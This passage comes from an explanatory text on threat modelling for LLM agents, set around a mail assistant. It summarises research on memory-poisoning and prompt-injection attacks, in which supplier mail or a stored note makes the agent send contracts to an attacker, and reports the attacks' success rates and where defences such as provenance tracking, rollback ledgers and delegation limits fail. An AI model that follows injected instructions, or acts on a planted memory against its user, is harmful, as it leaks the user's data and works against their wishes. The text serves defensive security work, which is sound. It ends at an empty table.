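Xu and colleagues use *control flow* to mean which tools an agent calls and in what order. In a memory control flow attack, an attacker gets a rule about tool use into the agent's memory, and the agent later follows it during a harmless task. The attack counts as successful only if the stored rule changes what the agent does.

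The researchers tested three models from 2025, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They selected 36 tools from each of two popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex. They paired each tool with a version that did the same job but was labelled as risky, and told the agent to prefer the safe version by default. They then compared agents with no stored preference, a harmless one, and one that favoured the risky tool. In the main tests, they cleared the conversation between storing the preference and setting the task, as in the clean session on day 8, so that any effect of the preference could come only through memory.

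The agents never chose the risky tool when they had no preference or a harmless one, but they chose it in 97% to 100% of trials with the malicious preference. A second test used tasks whose steps had a required order, such as checking a payment before making it. The stored rule led agents to skip or reorder steps in 53% to 69% of those trials. The percentages are consistent with 36 trials for each combination of model and toolkit, so differences of a few points mean little.

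The effect was also hard to undo by talking to the agent. When the user told it to use the safe tools, it went back to the risky ones in later tasks every time. The correction had not removed the stored entry. An employee who notices the strange copy address on day 8 should therefore delete the note as well as tell the assistant to stop.

Adding 100 harmless entries to the memory barely helped, and the attack still succeeded in 92% to 100% of trials. Summarising the conversation before saving it helped more, as the malicious rule was then saved to memory in only 61% to 64% of trials. The agent followed the rule whenever it was saved.

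These figures are strong evidence that a stored sentence can control tool choice, but weaker evidence about the day-1 mail. In the experiment, the user openly asked the agent to store the rule. A mail would have to get its rule stored without the user's help, and the main results don't measure how often that works. The agent's basic instructions also told it to follow the user's stored preferences, so an agent that obeyed the rule was partly doing what its developers had asked. One variation removed a sentence that gave those preferences priority, and success stayed at 94% or more, but the basic instructions printed in the paper still contain the general order to follow them.

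Xu and colleagues also tried a defence that is easy to draw. It splits the single data store into two, one for the developer's rules and one for user preferences. A stronger version also instructs the agent to follow the rules whenever the two conflict. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent still chose the risky tool.

| Toolkit and model | One store | Two stores | Two stores, rules take priority |
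|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Splitting the store did little without the priority instruction, and the instruction's effect varied greatly by toolkit. Claude followed the malicious preference in 3% of trials with one toolkit and 58% with the other. Text from both stores still enters the same context, and only the model's judgement gives the rules priority. A reader who saw two separate stores on a diagram would probably expect more protection than the split provides.

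### Recording where an entry came from

MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches a history to each memory entry. Before any sensitive action, such as sending mail, ordinary code, rather than the model, checks that history and decides whether to allow the action.

Each entry carries a digital signature that identifies its writer, and a log that only allows additions records that it exists. The entry also lists its parents, meaning the texts that were in the context when the agent wrote it, with a weight between 0 and 1 for how much each one influenced it. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted content to 3 for external content. A new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight is above a chosen threshold:

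level(entry) = max of level(parent), over parents with weight > threshold

In the simplest version, everything in the context counts as a parent with weight 1. The archiving note then has the correspondent's mail as a parent and receives level 3. On day 8, the harness can still retrieve the note, but when the model requests a mail to the address it contains, a gate between the model's request and the mail tool refuses. The gate can also ask the user, or replace a suspect value with one from an approved source. A company could require, for example, that a recipient's address come from the employee's request or the company address book. (A later section covers labels of this kind outside memory.)

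Checking the signature alone would not have stopped the mail. Ouyang and Hou ran a two-session test closely matching this case, in which an agent summarised an outside vendor's document into memory and retrieved only the summary in the next session. Both the undefended agent and an agent that checked signatures but not parents sent the harmful mail. The signature was genuine because an authorised writer had produced the summary, but, like the STRIDE tampering question, it showed only that nobody had altered the note. MemLineage blocked the mail because the summary still had the vendor's document as its parent.

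The agent in that test followed a script, so the test shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed against a real model. Ouyang and Hou also ran the two-session test on live models. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10, while GPT-5.2 never made it. With MemLineage, no harmful calls went through, but with so few trials the true rate could be above 10%. In a separate live run of their main attacks, with one trial for each combination, even the undefended agent never acted on the planted memory.

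These rates are far below the 97% to 100% that Xu and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and also presented the text differently. Xu and colleagues presented it as the user's own preference to an agent instructed to follow such preferences, while Ouyang and Hou's model saw a summary of a vendor's document. The mail assistant's risk probably depends a good deal on which of these setups its memory resembles.

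MemLineage's protection depends on its record of parents. If the harness fails to record the mail as a parent, the note has no untrusted ancestor and counts as trusted. The same thing can happen gradually when a second model estimates the weights. Suppose the weight is 0.9 for the first rewriting of a text and falls by 30% with each further one. By the fifth rewriting it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the warning disappears. Stricter settings close these gaps in the scripted tests, but one of them also blocks a legitimate mail based on a note that the user saved directly, unless the user confirms it again.

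The gate applies only to actions, so MemLineage also lets a false note influence what the assistant tells the employee. If the employee asks on day 8 where contracts should go, the assistant may recommend the attacker's address. The employee might then type that address into the next request, where it would come from a trusted source.

### Checking that the memory is the latest version

Another attacker might restore an old copy of the whole memory without changing the wording of any note. Suppose the employee once told the assistant that a law firm could receive contracts, and later withdrew the permission. Someone with access to the company's storage then restores last month's file, which predates the withdrawal. Every note in it is genuine, has a valid signature and was derived from trustworthy sources, but the permission is out of date.

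*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for this problem. Before each request, a component called the Context Guard computes a digest of the agent's memory and tool descriptions. The digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any of that content changes. The guard compares it with the latest authorised digest, which a separate group of protected machines keeps in a ledger. If the two differ, the agent stops. After each request, the guard records the new digest in the ledger before making the change final. If the employee edits the memory by hand, they have to approve that exact change.

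The ledger has to be kept off the machine because an attacker who restores the whole machine to an earlier state also restores any signatures or version numbers stored on it. Jin and colleagues tested this with an agent whose user had withdrawn a code review service's authorisation. After the attacker restored the old memory, the unprotected agent leaked code to the service in all 10 trials. ElephantAgent prevented the leak in all 10. With four of the five other defences tested, including MemLineage, the agent leaked the code every time, and with the fifth it did so in 7 trials. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MemLineage, since Jin and colleagues used a third party's implementation and Ouyang and Hou had excluded attackers who compromise the host.

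ElephantAgent would not stop the archiving note. On day 1, the assistant saves the note through the normal process, so the guard records the resulting memory as the latest authorised version. On day 8, the memory's digest matches that version, and the assistant sends the contract. Jin and colleagues tested an injection that arrived through an ordinary tool result, and their system accepted it in all 10 trials, as its design implies.

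In such a case, ElephantAgent lets an auditor go through the recorded versions, find the first one that contains the injected text and restore the one before it. In the tests, a language model acting as auditor picked the right step in all 10 injected sessions and raised no alarm in 10 clean ones. Those sessions had only five recorded steps each, so finding one false preference among months of ordinary notes could be much harder. Restoring the day-1 version would not retrieve the contract, and it would remove every legitimate note saved since then, which the employee would have to add again.

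ElephantAgent deals with tampering as the STRIDE table defines it, while MemLineage deals with harmful changes that the assistant had permission to make. A company worried about both would need both kinds of check, though neither paper tests them together.

They also differ in how well a DFD can show them. The standard symbols are enough for ElephantAgent. The guard is a process, the ledger is a data store, arrows connect the two, and a trust boundary surrounds the protected machines. MemLineage's gate can also be drawn as a process, between the harness and the mail tool. But a DFD can't show MemLineage's parent links, because they connect one note to another inside a single data store.

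A team that keeps the plain symbol can still write down the missing information for each kind of note. The mail assistant's entry for recipient preferences might specify that only the user's own request may create a preference, that each preference expires after 30 days, and that none may add a recipient without approval. The harness would have to enforce these rules, and the first would have kept the archiving note out of memory on day 1.

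## Representing who the agent is and whose authority it uses

A rule that only the user's own request may create a preference works only if the harness can identify who made each request. Three STRIDE categories, spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege, also assume an identifiable principal, the party to whom a system attributes actions and rights. The principal is clearly the employee when an employee sends mail from an ordinary mail program, but when the mail assistant sends it, the principal could be the employee, the assistant or whoever wrote the text that the model acted on.

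### Four meanings of identity

An agent's identity can mean any of four things. The *credential* is what the agent presents to other software, such as a token that gives it access to a mailbox. The *user* is the person the agent acts for. The *model and prompt version* is the model and developer's instructions that produced a particular output. The *continuing agent* is what an employee means by "my assistant", including the notes it has collected over months. Each can change while the other three stay the same.

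| Event | Credential | User | Model and prompt version | Continuing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company replaces an expired token | changes | same | same | same |
| A colleague takes over the assistant and its service account | same | changes | same | same |
| The provider replaces the model behind the service account | same | same | changes | same |
| The company starts a new assistant, with empty memory, under the old account | same | same | same | changes |

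These differences matter after an incident. Replacing a stolen token shuts out the thief but does not remove any false notes from the agent's memory. A colleague who takes over the assistant also inherits the previous employee's saved preferences, which the harness may present to the model as the colleague's own.

Replacing the model is the hardest change to notice, because the mail server accepts the same token as before and logs the same account. But if the new model follows instructions in mail more readily, the company's earlier security tests no longer describe the assistant it is running. Some designs make such replacements routine. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose that software request a capability by a stable name and that the system choose among the models, agents or people able to supply it. Under this design, the log has to record which model,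 agent or person did the work.

In a draft concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what data an agent's identity should contain, and whether it should be fixed or last only for one task. The answer probably depends on which identity they mean. A credential is safer if it expires with the task, but an agent that continues across tasks needs a name that lasts for years, so that an investigator can connect its actions. The harness also has to record the model and prompt version at every call.

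### An agent that outlasts its model

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, give the continuing agent a definition:

persistent agent = (I, M, B)

The identity record, I, holds the agent's name, relationships and values. M is the agent's private memory and unfinished work. B is its "body", which consists of the versioned code, prompts, tools and policies. The replaceable parts are the model, the software that runs it, the host computer, and the chat accounts through which people reach the agent.

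Zhao and Zhao tried this on an established agent to see whether it would still count as the same agent after its parts had changed. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back. They then replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, which changed both the model and the software around it, and finally moved the agent from Slack to Telegram. The identity record, the memory, the version of the body and 22 past task numbers all survived. They tested only one agent, which had no work in progress. They could record which models their software requested, but had no independent proof of which ones the providers ran. They don't claim that the agent behaved the same way afterwards.

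In this scheme, changing the prompt creates a new version of the agent, but changing the model does not. That suits someone who wants to keep an assistant for years, but someone investigating why the agent sent a contract to a stranger needs to know which model it used as much as which prompt.

If someone copies the agent's files to a second server, both copies have the same name and memories, so these can't show which copy is authorised. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a counter that rises when the agent moves or restarts, and their software blocks actions from any copy with an old number. In a separate set of supervised tests, the software blocked all 14 copies that the agent had left behind.

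The counter works only where software checks it, and an outside mail server doesn't. A stray copy with a working token can therefore keep sending mail, a case that Zhao and Zhao exclude from their guarantees. A company that moves the mail assistant to a new server should also revoke the old token. The diagram doesn't show the need for this, because it has one circle for the harness however many copies are running.

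### Three ways to draw the agent

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, a post by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes an agent as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. The mail assistant's diagram already has separate symbols for the memory and the data flows. A team can draw the remaining part, the one that acts, in three ways. The diagram used so far produces 84 STRIDE questions, which is the baseline for the totals below.

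| Drawing | Total questions | Questions about the agent itself | Questions that vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and model as one process inside the company boundary | 72 | All six categories | The model's own six, and six about the arrows between harness and model |
| Harness and model as one external entity | 68 | Spoofing and repudiation | The same twelve, plus tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege for the agent |
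| Harness as a process, model as an external entity | 80 | All six for the harness, spoofing and repudiation for the model | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege for the model |

If the diagram shows the agent as a single process, the analyst still asks whether someone could use the agent to gain rights. But the diagram has no arrow where the analyst can mark a check on the model's tool requests. It also gives the analyst no cue to ask whether the provider can read the context, or whether the model that answers is the one the company tested.

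An external entity is the right symbol for somebody else's agent. The supplier's mail may come from such an agent, which can make the spoofing and repudiation questions hard to answer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post on agent identity, warns that companies may struggle to tell an agent from a human customer, especially if the customer has given the agent a password. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources from the first stage of their project.

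Drawing the company's own assistant as an external entity hides too much. The analyst would check for elevation of privilege only at the tools, not at the agent, and at the tools will see an authorised client sending a valid command. Because data must pass through a process to get from an external entity to a data store, the analyst would also have to move the persistent memory inside the rectangle. That removes one data store and two arrows, and the total falls to 59.

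Separating the harness from the model matches what the company controls. It also narrows the harness's elevation-of-privilege question to whether text from an untrusted party can make the harness use a right on someone else's behalf. The separation can drop the question about tampering with the model, so the running example keeps that question by drawing the model as a process outside the company boundary.

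### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate rights on another party's behalf. The textbook example is a compiler that has permission to write to the billing file on a shared computer. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. This happens without a stolen password or any new rights for the compiler. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, counts confused deputies among the old security problems that extend directly to agents.

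Suppose the employee asks the mail assistant to deal with the morning's mail. A customer asks for the current price list, and the supplier's message contains a request for its rival's contract. The assistant sends both. In each case, a correspondent prompted the email, the harness presented a valid token and the mail tool ran a permitted command. The employee wanted the price list sent and would have strongly objected to sending the contract, but an ordinary access check uses only the credential, the action and the object, with no input for whose wishes the action serves.

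If the assistant uses the employee's own password, the log shows that the employee sent the contract. If the employee denies sending it, the company cannot easily establish who did. NIST gives the same warning about agents that run under a user's local account. Its remedy is to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. The log would then show that the assistant sent the contract while acting for the employee. This is an improvement, but the log still wouldn't show the supplier.

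A separate identity therefore helps with repudiation but does little to prevent the confused deputy problem. NIST's later guidance is consistent with this. In October 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, preventing a confused deputy requires several of them together: delegation, least privilege, access decisions made by deterministic rules, and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try.

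Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, goes further and traces every tool-layer attack in 116 papers to one cause, "principal trust inversion". The term fits the supplier's mail, where an outsider's text directs the assistant against the employee's wishes. However, Chu classified the papers without a second reader, so the claim that every attack has this cause should be treated with some caution.

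### What to write on the arrow

The missing information belongs on the arrow from the harness to the mail tool, where a request from the model becomes an action. In the table, delegated rights are the kinds of action the employee has allowed, and scope limits which mail, recipients and files those rights cover.

| Annotation | Summarising the morning's mail | Answering requests for prices | Helps with |
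|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting party | The employee, in this session | The employee, in this session | Repudiation |
| Delegated rights | Search and read mail | Search and read mail, send replies | Elevation of privilege |
| Scope | Mail received today | Replies to the sender, with files from the price-list folder | Elevation of privilege |
| Expiry | End of the task | End of the day | Spoofing with a stolen token |
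| Model and prompt version | Recorded at every call | Recorded at every call | Repudiation |

The supplier's trick fails during the summary because the employee has not delegated the right to send anything. The assistant may reply to the supplier when answering price requests, but the contract is not in the price-list folder. An injected instruction could still make the assistant quote the wrong price, because quoting prices is within its delegated scope.

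The rule behind both columns is short:

permitted actions = rights of the agent's credential ∩ rights delegated for the task

If the assistant passes part of the task to another agent, Sharma and Shah require that the new delegation never grant more authority than the one it came from, and that the chain of delegations remain visible. They point out that an ordinary trace can record every call without showing which delegation allowed it. They propose an architecture but report no experiments.

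The annotation is useful only if the harness sets the delegation from the employee's request before the model reads any mail. If the model set it afterwards, the supplier's text could widen it. Even when the harness sets the delegation first, a vague request such as "deal with this morning's mail" could justify almost any right. Booth and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

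Asking the employee to approve anything outside the delegation helps only if the requests are rare. NIST compares frequent requests to attacks in which criminals flood a person with login prompts until the person accepts one. This is a serious objection to the rule that a run must ask before sending once it has read a mail, because most of an office assistant's work involves reading mail and then sending something. Approving by reflex also makes the log unreliable, because it records the employee's consent to a mail they never considered.

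Existing standards can carry much of this information while the assistant runs. OAuth 2.0 gives a program limited access through tokens, and its extension Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions. Transaction Tokens, a newer specification, is intended to pass the permissions along a chain of calls. A bearer token works for anyone who obtains it, so NIST favours short-lived tokens and protocols that make the sender prove it holds a matching key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

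NIST does not say that any of these standards records whose text prompted a request. Booth and colleagues list tracking the sources of prompts and data as a separate area of work. The model version is also a weak entry, because the company usually cannot verify the version the provider reports.

None of this is settled. Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page from NIST's NCCoE, still lists the project's status as soliciting comments. ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI.)

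A diagram can show only the rule for each field. The token and the log should record the actual employee, expiry time and model version, and a reviewer needs both records to check that the harness follows the diagram.

### Treating the agent as a possible insider

Bishop Fox reports that some organisations begin threat modelling by assuming that their own agents are insider threats. It doesn't name these organisations or give any results, so the case for this approach depends on whether it raises useful questions.

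In an insider analysis, the analyst lists what the holder of an account could do if they wanted to harm the company. The mail assistant could forward anything in the mailbox, write to customers in the employee's name, save false notes, and leak data in the addresses it fetches. Even an analyst who had never heard of prompt injection would find the stolen contract this way, but not with the STRIDE questions. They would also find the contract sent out on day 8 because of a poisoned memory, since the analysis is based on the account's rights, regardless of where the instruction came from.

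Some controls on employees also work for agents. Bishop Fox describes a flight-booking agent that can write to the database of travel approvals, so someone who manipulated it could have it approve a purchase that nobody authorised. Few companies would let an employee approve their own expenses, and the same separation of duties would let the agent read approvals but not write them. For the mail assistant, a person or a separate program could approve each new outside recipient of a contract.

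Other controls on employees, such as the threat of dismissal, don't work on agents. Monitoring is also weaker. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes compromised agents that approve payments or change contracts while their actions look legitimate in audit logs. Attacks on agents also scale more easily. One malicious email sent to 500 employees could misdirect 500 assistants on the same morning, whereas an outsider would have to bribe 500 people one at a time.

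The insider label can also lead a team to blame the wrong source. The assistant had no plan to steal the contract, and a team that records "malicious assistant" as the threat may never look at the supplier's mail. The team would then know the possible harm but not the route to it, so it couldn't tell whether to put a check on incoming mail, on memory or on the outgoing message.

I would keep the diagram and use the insider comparison to add one question about the model. The standard symbols have no shape for an insider, but the note "may request anything the harness permits" beside the model's circle is enough. The team can then name, for each arrow leaving the harness, the control that would still hold if the note were true.

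## New diagram symbols for models and agents

A note beside the model's circle helps only if someone on the team thinks to write it. Several groups have given models and agents their own element types, each with its own set of questions, just as a circle prompts analysts to consider all six STRIDE categories. Shostack thinks DFDs don't need this extension because a list of threats can serve the same purpose. The new symbols are therefore worth learning only if they help analysts find threats they would miss with a plain diagram and a good list.

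### Models and harnesses in pytm

pytm is a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security software and guidance. Its users describe a system in a short Python program, from which pytm produces a DFD, a sequence diagram and a list of possible threats.

In 2026 the project added two element types, LLM and Agent, to existing ones such as Process and Datastore. A contributor, volkthienpreecha (2026), first put the settings for launching tools on the LLM element. The maintainer izar suggested a new element to separate the model from the harness, since both are common and people also use language models without an agent's harness. volkthienpreecha then moved the settings to the Agent element, which represents the harness. A translation service that makes one model call and displays the result needs only an LLM element, while the mail assistant needs both.

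The analyst fills in properties for each element. The table lists the properties that pytm's sample program includes for the two new types, and the question each one raises about the mail assistant.

| Element | Property | Question about the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | `isThirdParty`, `isSelfHosted` | Who else can read the mail in the context? |
| LLM | `processesPersonalData` | Does that mail contain details about customers or staff? |
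| LLM | `processesUntrustedInput` | Can a stranger get text into the context? |
| LLM | `hasContentFiltering` | Does anything screen the text on its way in or out? |
| LLM | `hasSystemPrompt` | Could someone extract or override the developer's instructions? |
| Agent | `usesExternalTools` | What can the harness do outside its own program? |
| Agent | `validatesToolLaunchConfig` | Does the harness check the settings that start a tool? |

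The analyst now records hosting as a property instead of showing it by the choice of shape, and so can note that a provider runs the model and still treat it as an LLM.

The whole mail assistant fits in a short program:

```python
from pytm import (TM, Actor, Agent, Boundary, Dataflow,
                  Datastore, ExternalEntity, LLM, Process)

tm = TM("Mail assistant")
company = Boundary("Company")

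user = Actor("User")
correspondent = ExternalEntity("Correspondent")
website = ExternalEntity("Website")

harness = Agent("Harness")
harness.usesExternalTools = True
harness.validatesToolLaunchConfig = True

model = LLM("Hosted model")
model.isThirdParty = True
model.hasSystemPrompt = True
model.processesUntrustedInput = True
model.processesPersonalData = True

mail_tool = Process("Mail tool")
web_tool = Process("Web tool")
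mailbox = Datastore("Mailbox")
memory = Datastore("Persistent memory")

for part in (harness, mail_tool, web_tool, mailbox, memory):
    part.inBoundary = company

pairs = [(user, harness), (harness, model),
         (harness, mail_tool), (harness, web_tool),
         (harness, memory), (mail_tool, mailbox),
         (mail_tool, correspondent), (web_tool, website)]

for a, b in pairs:
    Dataflow(a, b, f"{a.name} to {b.name}")
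    Dataflow(b, a, f"{b.name} to {a.name}")

tm.process()
```

The last loop creates the 16 data flows, so the program describes the same 25 elements as the drawing.

pytm then compares the elements with a file of threats. Each threat has a target, which lists the element types it can apply to, and a condition, which is a line of Python code. If the condition is true for an element of the right type, pytm reports the threat there. For example, one rule warns of a buffer overflow in any process that reads environment variables (settings supplied by the operating system) and neither cleans its input nor checks its length.

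Nine of the threats concern language models: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, data leaking to a third-party provider, poisoned training data, excessive agency, arbitrary code execution, jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules), disclosure through the model's output, and untrusted settings for launching a tool.

With the new symbols, if the company replaced the hosted model with the fixed-rule mail sorter, the analyst would change one element from LLM to Process, and a threat that targets only LLMs would no longer apply. Plain STRIDE produced the same 84 questions for both versions. The analyst also needs less expertise. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection can still work out that strangers can send the company mail, and a rule can then identify the threat.

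However, the warning is only reliable if the analyst's answers are accurate. The yes-or-no properties listed for pytm's Server element default to "no", except the one that puts the element in scope, and a rule such as the one about buffer overflows produces no warning unless someone changes the relevant answer. An analyst who regards suppliers as trusted business partners might answer "no" to the question about untrusted input and miss the most important warning.

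The properties are also coarse. `processesUntrustedInput` applies to the whole model, so it has the same value whether a stranger's text can cause an email to be sent or only a misleading summary. The properties don't show the 16 source-effect pairs.

A team can write more specific rules. None of the nine threat names mentions persistent memory, although the one for indirect prompt injection refers to retrieved content, which could include saved notes. A rule with Agent as its target could have this condition:

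```python
target.usesExternalTools is True and any(
    f.source.oneOf(Datastore) for f in target.inputs)
```

The condition is true for any harness that uses tools and reads from a data store, so it would direct the analyst to the arrow that carries the archiving note on day 8. It would be true even if the user were the only one who could write to that store, because it depends only on whether the arrow exists, not on where the notes came from.

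Longer conditions could follow several arrows back to an outsider. A rule that checked only the harness's immediate neighbours would miss the supplier, whose text reaches the harness through the mail tool. But nearly every path in the mail assistant runs through the harness, so a rule that followed enough arrows would connect every source to every effect and report all 16 pairs, which the analyst could have assumed without it.

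The Agent in pytm's sample program has an arrow to a database but none to either of the sample's two language models, so a diagram can contain a harness without showing which model chooses its actions. pytm can also check how far the system's description has fallen behind its code, but this check will not detect that a provider has replaced the hosted model, because no file on the company's side changes.

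### Prompts and models as assets

ThreatFinderAI starts from assets, the things an attacker might want to steal, alter or disable. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a web tool that adds 72 AI-specific symbols to the usual arrows and trust boundaries. Each symbol represents an asset from a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and belongs to a category such as data, model, procedure, actor or infrastructure. Prompts and pre-trained models have their own symbols.

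The analyst first names the asset and the property that matter most, such as customer data and its confidentiality, and then draws the system. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing and looks them up in three threat catalogues, from ENISA, OWASP and MITRE. The analyst then decides which of the suggested threats apply and chooses countermeasures.

In the mail assistant's diagram, a prompt symbol would turn the context from a label on an arrow into an object that the analyst has to examine. The analyst would ask what the context contains and who can add to it, which includes anyone who can send the employee mail. The symbol for a pre-trained model would lead the analyst to ask where the model came from. Von der Assen and colleagues want teams to draw the collection of training data even when a provider did it out of sight. That would add a data store, a training process and two arrows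 to the mail assistant's diagram, and 3 + 6 + 2 × 3 = 15 STRIDE questions. The company would have to ask the provider to answer most of them.

The lookup depends on what is in the diagram, and apparently not on how the parts connect. Von der Assen and colleagues call the structure behind it an attack graph, but it links kinds of asset to known threats without working out a route through a particular system. *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* (Wäspi, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the tool, prints the relevant code. For each asset category, the code selects the threats whose list of affected assets includes that category. If the harness could write notes but never read them back, a false note could not cause an email to leave the company, yet the suggested threats would be the same. Wäspi adds a language model that helps to find and check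 threats, but keeps ENISA's asset definitions.

ThreatFinderAI can also estimate losses. An expert estimates the best and worst cases for the cost of an incident and the number of incidents, and states how confident they are in each. The software fits a log-normal distribution to the costs, which allows for a few very large losses, and a Poisson distribution to the number of incidents. It draws 100,000 values from these distributions and reports an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic figure. For an attack as new as a poisoned assistant memory, the expert's inputs would be little more than guesses, and the simulation cannot make them more accurate.

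To evaluate the tool, von der Assen and colleagues asked participants to recreate a threat model that security and data science experts had made for a healthcare platform, and the experts then assessed the results. A separate case study covered a language model application for a law firm. Users responded well to the tool, and von der Assen and colleagues conclude that it supports threat identification. They acknowledge that nobody could prove the experts' own model complete. Success at this task also doesn't show how much the 72 symbols contributed compared with the three catalogues behind them.

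*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) uses assets more selectively. The analyst records what an adversary could do to each asset, including capabilities that come with components from other suppliers. Software then matches these capabilities against a knowledge base of the capabilities that known attacks require. In the mail assistant, an outside correspondent can add text to the context but cannot alter the model. That correspondent could carry out an attack that requires only adding text, but an attack that also requires altering the model would need someone with access to the provider. This is more useful to an analyst than a list of every known problem with pre-trained models.

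### Deterministic, probabilistic and human components

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) proposes a notation called Agentology, which uses different symbols for deterministic agents, probabilistic agents and humans. The term "agent" is broad enough here to include the controller of a heating system. A probabilistic agent is one whose actions nobody can predict, because they depend on too many internal parameters and outside influences.

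Two of their diagrams show why the type can matter. In one, people correct a language model's errors before its text becomes training material for later models, and the web keeps its quality. In the other, a deterministic crawler collects the text without checking it, and the errors accumulate. A plain DFD would show the crawler as a circle and the people probably as a rectangle, but it would not mark the model as the unpredictable part of either loop.

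In the mail assistant, the harness and the two tools are deterministic, the model is probabilistic and the employee is human. The symbols prompt the analyst to ask what stands between each unpredictable component and each effect on the outside world. The model's output must pass through the harness and then a tool, both of which run ordinary code, so a developer can add a check to either.

To find prompt injection, however, an analyst needs to know whether a component can treat data as an instruction and what effects that can have. Agentology has no symbol for either, and the analyst can't infer them from how predictable the component is. A spam filter based on machine learning can be hard to predict, but a message can at worst end up in the wrong folder. A database server follows fixed rules and will still execute an attacker's command if a program passes it on without checking it.

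Its line styles may be more useful. One shows an agent passing on information or delegating a task, another shows communication or an assignment that expects a response, and a third shows agents coordinating through a change in their surroundings. The mail assistant's sessions on day 1 and day 8 never exchange a message, but the first changes a store that the second reads, so the third style could connect them directly. The plain DFD needed two copies of the whole diagram to show the same link.

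Darius and colleagues designed Agentology to study failures that arise when many agents interact, such as blackouts and unstable energy markets. It has no symbols for data stores or trust boundaries, so it could not replace the DFD in a security review.

### Agents in business-process diagrams

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is a standard way to draw how an organisation does its work. It shows tasks, the participants responsible for them and the points where the route divides (called gateways). Unlike a DFD, it shows the order in which tasks happen.

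BPMN already distinguishes several kinds of task. A script task runs fixed logic, a service task calls a particular service, and a user task needs a person. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) adds an Agentic Task, which a language model agent carries out. Its settings can specify the instructions, model and available tools. Most of the team work for Semtation, whose product SemTalk turns these diagrams into running software.

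The process diagram determines when a task runs and what can follow it, and the agent determines how to do the task. For each Agentic Task, a security analyst would ask which tools it has and whether it needs them. The mail assistant's morning summary could be one Agentic Task that cannot send mail, much like an approved workflow in *GraphFlow*. Answering customers could be another process, in which an Agentic Task drafts a reply, a script task checks the recipient, a user task asks the employee for approval and a service task sends the mail.

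How much this helps depends on the size of the tasks. If a team put the whole mail assistant into one Agentic Task with every tool, all 3,125 five-step sequences would still be possible within that task.

Gateways can also look safer than they are. In SemTalk, a gateway applies a fixed condition to variables that earlier tasks have set, and an agent can set some of them. Suppose the process sends an email without approval whenever the variable "routine" is true. If the model sets that variable after reading the supplier's message, the supplier may be able to get the email sent without approval, even though the gateway is deterministic. For every gateway after an Agentic Task, the analyst should find out who or what set the values it tests.

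Fillies and colleagues also introduce the Agentic Participant, a reusable capability that other agents can call as a tool. It may contain a single agent or an entire process with further agents, people and services, and the caller doesn't need that information. This is convenient for developers but a problem for analysts, who have to examine the contents of each one to find out what a call can cause.

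Fillies and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Ait and others, which adds "AgenticTasks" and "AgenticLanes" to BPMN (a lane is a strip of the diagram that holds one participant's tasks). The proposal is meant to represent agents' roles, trust and uncertainty, and how several agents work together and combine their results. A mark for uncertainty would help the analyst consider what happens if an agent makes a mistake of its own, but it would be less useful for injected instructions, because an agent can follow one with complete confidence.

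### Three methods on one commercial system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons of such methods on a real system. In June 2025 they searched a database of research papers and found 337 candidates. They narrowed these to 137 by reading titles and abstracts, and then to 8 by reading the full texts. Four of the eight dealt with older forms of machine learning. Only two offered software support, and both described ThreatFinderAI.

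They selected three methods for generative AI:

- AIaaS, short for AI-as-a-Service, uses an ordinary DFD. It groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn, short for Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input, uses a diagram close to a DFD and a fixed set of attacks on those three targets.
- ThreatFinderAI uses its own symbols and searches its catalogues automatically.

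Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied all three to the commercial mail-processing system described earlier, focusing on four processes that involve generative AI and the flows in and out of them. They measured coverage by comparing the results with the ten kinds of risk in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications.

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
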